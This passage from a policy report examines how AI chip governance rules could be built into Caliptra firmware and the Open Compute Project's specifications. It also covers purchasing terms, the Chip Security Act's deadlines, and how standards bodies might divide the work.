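Existing chips couldn't adopt this version because nobody can change their read-only code. The chipmakers would also have to agree on the design, since CHIPS Alliance wants them to use the shared code without modification.

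There may be an easier way in subsystem mode, where Caliptra's updatable firmware starts before Caliptra checks the manifest of the chip's other firmware. A new version of Caliptra's firmware could contain the regulator's public key and reject any manifest without the regulator's signature. This would cover the accelerator's main firmware, which a rule on logging or licensing would usually concern. The chipmaker would need to raise the security version so that owners couldn't return to earlier Caliptra firmware that lacks the check.

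Another option is to split the owner's signing key so that the company and regulator must work together to produce one ordinary signature. Caliptra would check this signature as usual, so the specification wouldn't have to change. The two parties would have to generate the key jointly, because otherwise the company might keep a complete copy. The chip would also have to prevent the company from replacing the key through ownership transfer.

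An additional signer has less power than the holder of a licence key, because refusing to sign doesn't stop a server that is already running approved firmware. The main drawback is delay. If a chipmaker fixed a serious vulnerability and the regulator took five days to review the fix, every affected chip would stay exposed for those five days. A faster review would be less likely to find a hidden way around the rule.

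### How much integration work standards save

Suppose a regulator wants licence cards for servers from four makers, each with three generations in use, or 12 models in all. The figures below are invented and are in weeks of one engineer's work. They assume three card designs can serve all 12 models if the makers follow shared standards.

| Task | Separate designs | Shared standards |
|---|---|---|
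| Reading attestation reports | 12 × 5 = 60 | 10 + 12 × 1 = 22 |
| Card hardware | 12 × 20 = 240 | 3 × 20 = 60 |
| Firmware support for each main board | 12 × 10 = 120 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| Testing power control and repairs | 12 × 8 = 96 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| Total | 516 | 298 |

Standards cut the work by about 42% in this example, mostly because cards are reused. If every model needed its own card despite the standard, the total would be 478 weeks and the saving only 7%. If each maker then released a fourth generation that accepted an existing card, those four models would take 76 weeks instead of 172.

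Real cards have had compatibility problems, such as those Antmicro had to solve to manage an Intel board, so the assumption that cards can be reused seems optimistic. Savings are more likely in reading attestation reports, because a verifier can use the same SPDM messages and report format even if the cards aren't interchangeable.

The cost difference is small, since even 516 weeks is about ten years of one engineer's work, which costs far less than a large fleet of AI servers. Standards may matter more because they reduce the number of designs outsiders have to review and the time before a rule can take effect. But a flaw in a shared card could let owners bypass the licence, or let an attacker cut the power, on every server model that uses it.

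## The Open Compute Project as a place to set AI chip governance requirements

For several makers to build the same licence card or sign the same kind of usage report, someone has to write the requirement and persuade them to follow it. The OCP already does this for connectors, management commands and security features. It could publish a governance requirement without waiting for a government, but it could not legally force companies to follow it.

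### How the OCP approves a specification

Suppose a member wants accelerators to report a signed count of their arithmetic operations. Under the rules in the Open Compute Project's *Operating Structure and Policy* (2024) and the steps in the Open Compute Project's *How to Contribute*, the proposal would go roughly like this:

1. The member sends a short summary to the leaders of the relevant project, such as the one for servers.
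2. It signs a licence agreement for the work. If several companies write the specification together, they all sign the same terms.
3. The companies draft the specification and present it to the project's community.
4. The project's leaders review the draft, and its representative on the OCP's Steering Committee endorses it.
5. The Steering Committee votes.
6. The authors sign a final agreement that lets others use the specification, and the OCP publishes it.

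Under governance rules that the Open Compute Project (2023) has since archived, anyone could join a project call, but only members could contribute. Those rules would let a regulator's engineers follow the discussion without becoming members, but they would need membership to submit a text.

The Steering Committee has one elected representative from each top-level project and three co-chairs selected by OCP staff. If there were ten top-level projects, for example, the committee would have 13 members, and a proposal would need seven votes under the 2023 majority rule.

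The OCP judges proposals against five tenets: efficiency, openness, impact, scale and sustainability. The Open Compute Project's *2023 OCP Product Specification Template* (2023) requires a specification to meet at least four, including sustainability. A specification that only covered counting operations might struggle to meet the sustainability tenet, so the member would probably do better to add the count to an existing specification, such as the one for managing accelerators.

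Under the 2023 rules, a product was also expected to be on sale within 120 days. If the committee still applies it, this expectation would favour functions that a chipmaker has already built over ones that a regulator wants but no chipmaker has built yet.

Specifications come in three levels of detail. A base specification sets the general requirements and interfaces, a design specification adds enough detail to start developing a particular board, and a product specification lets different factories build functionally identical products. A rule in a base specification would apply to the most products, but more companies would have to agree to it. The OCP also publishes requirements documents, which contain best practices and recommendations. These documents need approval only from the project's leaders, its committee representative and the OCP's staff, so they would be an easier place to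 start.

### What a licence and a product mark require

The OCP doesn't own the designs that members contribute. All its licences let others use and modify the designs without paying a fee. A company could therefore take a published accelerator design, remove the operation counter and build the rest without breaking the licence.

The OCP has more control over its product marks. A product can carry the "OCP Inspired" mark if it complies fully with an approved specification. The "OCP Accepted" mark also requires public design files, and the product must follow a design or product specification because a base specification isn't detailed enough. Companies at every membership level can apply, according to the Open Compute Project's *About the Solution Providers*.

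Under the 2023 rules, the maker filled in a supplier checklist and reapplied every year. The OCP could also ask for firmware, BMC source code or a security profile. This process relies mostly on documents from the maker and covers the product as sold. If an owner bought a recognised control card and then installed different firmware, the OCP would have no mark to withdraw from that owner.

### Who decides what goes into Caliptra

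Caliptra began at the OCP. When the project joined CHIPS Alliance, that group took over the circuit code, firmware and tests, while the OCP kept the hardware specification. A regulator that persuaded the OCP to change the specification would also need the people who control the code to implement the change.

Caliptra's four founders control those decisions. According to slides from CHIPS Alliance, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA make up the project's technical committee, which settles major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. The committee also decides how the project is governed and who may use the Caliptra trademark. If each company has one vote, a change needs three of the four, and any two companies can block it. (This committee is separate from CHIPS Alliance's own Technical Advisory Council, on which its top-tier members and its various projects have votes.)

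Outsiders can propose changes to Caliptra. Whitehead and Trippel explain in *Caliptra Contributing Process* that a contributor can submit a small fix directly as code, but a large change needs a written proposal covering its purpose, alternatives, timetable, test plan and who will maintain the new feature. The contributor can start work early, but the project won't accept the code until the committee approves the proposal. The consortium then tests the code, partly with proprietary tools, and signs off on anything critical to security.

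Requiring a regulator's signature on firmware would be a large change, since it would alter both the boot process and Caliptra's security. All four voting companies sell AI chips, run large fleets of them, or both, so the regulator would need votes from at least three companies that its rule would restrict.

It could instead copy the code, which has an open-source licence, and add the signature to its own version. Chipmakers would then have to adopt and maintain a second design, and they couldn't call it Caliptra without the committee's permission.

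### Requirements in purchasing terms

A large buyer can make suppliers follow a standard that no law requires by writing it into the technical terms of its orders. A supplier that can't meet those terms loses the sale. Designing two versions of a chip is expensive, so a feature that two or three cloud companies demand may end up in the chips everyone else buys.

In 2022, SemiAnalysis forecast that Microsoft and Google would require Caliptra in every major chip they bought. The forecast remains unconfirmed, and outsiders can't easily check it because supply contracts are usually confidential.

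The known facts about Intel suggest that Microsoft and Google don't require Caliptra in every chip they buy. Both have long bought Intel's server processors, and Intel's work on related projects doesn't commit it to putting Caliptra in them. The two buyers may require Caliptra only in some kinds of chip, accept an equivalent, or apply the requirement only to future products.

Buyers can check a supplier's claim that a product uses Caliptra, because a maker must pass a trademark audit before making that claim, according to Keysight's *Caliptra™️ Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*. Many makers combine the audit with a S.A.F.E. review. Keysight has an interest in promoting such reviews because it sells them, but the audit would be a convenient condition to write into an order.

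Purchasing terms work less well for governance because the buyer is the company the rule would restrict. A cloud company wants to know what firmware its chips are running, but it has little reason to demand a chip that stops working when a regulator withholds a licence. A government could set such terms for the AI servers it buys, but private companies own most large AI fleets.

### What members have accepted

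OCP members have already accepted some compulsory security features. The early management requirements for accelerators make signed measurements mandatory, and the security section of the OAM draft requires secure boot. The OCP's 2024 policies also provide for security checklists and written declarations that a contribution follows the community's guidelines. (The OCP calls these declarations "attestations", but they come from a company rather than a device.)

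The OCP has been less successful at grading security. It dropped its planned security badges, partly because nobody wanted a badge below gold, according to Lagar-Cavilla, and its S.A.F.E. reviews have no pass mark. A governance badge would probably do even worse, since few cloud companies would pay extra to let someone else restrict their accelerators.

OCP members seem willing to accept features that help them protect their own machines, but less willing to accept public comparisons. A signed identity or firmware report helps the owner as well as a regulator, while a licence requirement mostly helps the regulator. There is little evidence in the OCP's record that members would make a licence requirement compulsory.

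Hillier and Zhang considered a tenant's signature for ownership transfer, but the current version doesn't include it. A regulator's signature would presumably be harder to get adopted, because a regulator, unlike a tenant, isn't a paying customer.

### Whether the OCP is a suitable venue

The OCP's main advantage is that engineers from chipmakers and cloud companies already take part in it. If a regulator asked for hourly reports over a bus that was too slow to carry them, one of them would notice before the rule took effect. The OCP publishes its specifications, so researchers and smaller companies can look for weaknesses too. It also has working groups on attestation, control cards and accelerator management, so a regulator would not have to assemble that expertise itself.

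Companies choose which OCP specifications to follow. NVIDIA, for example, contributed the form factor of its HGX baseboard but kept using its own SXM modules. A chipmaker that disliked a governance rule adopted by the OCP could stay a member and build to another specification.

The companies with the most expertise also have the most to lose from governance requirements. The OCP's code of conduct bars participants from using the organisation for commercial interests, but it can't stop engineers from being influenced by their employers' interests. It would also be hard to find leaders without such ties. When Caliptra launched, for example, the Google executive who endorsed it was also on the OCP's board.

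A further difficulty is that a rule making accelerators harder to use or resell would fit badly with the OCP's purpose. Its *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* describes the organisation's work as bringing the practices of very large data centers to everyone. The OCP also lacks inspectors who could find out whether an owner had swapped a control card.

An optional interface would be a more realistic request. The OCP could define a standard field for an operation count or a location, and leave governments to decide who has to fill it in. Members could support this without voting to regulate themselves, and chipmakers wouldn't each have to invent their own format. Some might still object, because a government could more easily make an optional feature compulsory later.

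### Chinese companies and export rules

Chinese companies have helped write and use OCP designs. Baidu contributed the OAM specification with Facebook and Microsoft, and Lenovo, which has a headquarters in Beijing, designed the Argus card with Cloudflare. CHIPS Alliance's leadership page also lists Wayne Dai of VeriSilicon, a chip-design company in Shanghai.

A shared public specification could help with an international agreement. Chinese and American chipmakers could both build chips that produce signed reports following it, and each government's verifier could read them. But a US agency may not want to depend on a group in which companies from a rival country can contribute and vote.

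US export rules generally don't restrict unclassified technology that anyone can obtain freely, which would normally include a published OCP specification. They can restrict unpublished work, and the OCP expects some companies to discuss detailed designs under confidentiality agreements outside the organisation. If those discussions revealed controlled technology for an advanced AI chip, an American participant might need a licence to include a Chinese partner. The Commerce Department has made exceptions since 2020 for some standards work with companies on its restricted list, but these exceptions don't cover everything an engineer might want to share.

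Chinese companies could read the specification, so a governance feature would have to remain secure even when everyone knows how it works. Caliptra is already designed this way, with security that depends on secret keys rather than a secret design.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the closest thing the United States has to a law requiring governance functions for AI chips. The bill aims to stop smuggling to countries such as China and would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval on 26 March 2026 in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

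The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The approved version didn't require companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch, and it let existing security practices count as a mechanism.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions. A mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so a company might have time to move chips before an audit. Rehman also compares the deadlines with those in the original bill:

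| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 180 days | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Decision to require stronger mechanisms | Compulsory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

The first three deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law. If it became law in December 2026 with the March deadlines, exporters would need a basic mechanism by December 2027. That is too soon to design Caliptra into a new accelerator, so companies would have to rely on firmware, software or inspections. The decision on stronger mechanisms could come as late as December 2030, which would leave more time to write an OCP specification and build chips that follow it.

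The provisions that Rehman quotes describe what a mechanism must achieve and leave the choice of techniques to the Commerce Department. They don't mention the OCP or any technical standard, but Commerce could cite one when it writes the detailed rules. SPDM, now an ISO/IEC standard, would be an obvious candidate for checking a chip's identity, though it wouldn't establish the chip's location.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster later said that when NVIDIA's representatives spoke to him privately, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond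 to requests for comment.

Eastland's sources said in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, and that its text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the final package, as it has done every year for half a century.

That same week, NVIDIA announced that it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits. Having the seller set the terms, as NVIDIA is doing, may be a better model for governance than having buyers set them, because a chipmaker that might face penalties has a reason to impose conditions that its customers wouldn't choose.

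Of two companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. A separate bill that the Senate has passed would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. None of these measures needs a common firmware interface, but a whistleblower could reveal a substituted card that remote checks had missed.

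The government's enforcement budget may be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that carrying out the Act would cost $12 million through 2031, if Congress provided the money. If each employee cost $200,000 a year (an invented figure), $12 million would pay for 12 people for five years. They could review reports and investigate suspicious cases, but companies would have to do most of the routine checking.

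### Dividing the work between organisations

No organisation has to do everything. The table compares the OCP with four alternatives, including a treaty body that doesn't yet exist.

| Organisation | Write interfaces | Certify products | Set policy | Enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCP | Yes, for boards, cards and device security | Marks based mainly on makers' documents | Only for its own specifications and marks | Can refuse or withdraw a mark |
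| DMTF | Yes, including SPDM and Redfish | Offers test software | No | No |
| Trusted Computing Group | Yes, including the TPM and DICE | Yes, for TPMs | No | Can withhold certification |
| NIST | Guidelines and cryptographic standards | Validates cryptographic modules | Advises, unless a law or agency adopts its standards | No |
| Treaty body | Possible, but slow | Could approve laboratories and verifiers | Yes, if governments agree | Could inspect, if the treaty allows it |

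DMTF is a better place than the OCP to define a new message between a verifier and an accelerator, because it already maintains SPDM and Redfish. The Trusted Computing Group would be the natural choice for changing how chips derive their identities. NIST is more independent of the companies involved, and its validation of cryptographic modules shows that a government body can check products against a detailed technical standard. None of the three could order a cloud company to report its computing use.

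A treaty body could check chips that other countries make and use at home, which the Commerce Department can't do alone. Negotiating every field of a report between governments would be very slow, and the negotiators would probably need engineers from the same companies. They could instead agree on what each country must be able to verify and adopt existing interfaces for the details.

DMTF could define the message for reporting the operation count, and the OCP could add it to the accelerator requirements. If Congress gave the Commerce Department the authority, the department would then decide which chips have to report, how often, and what happens when a report doesn't arrive. Its rule should name exact versions of the specifications, since the OCP's members could later vote to remove the requirement.
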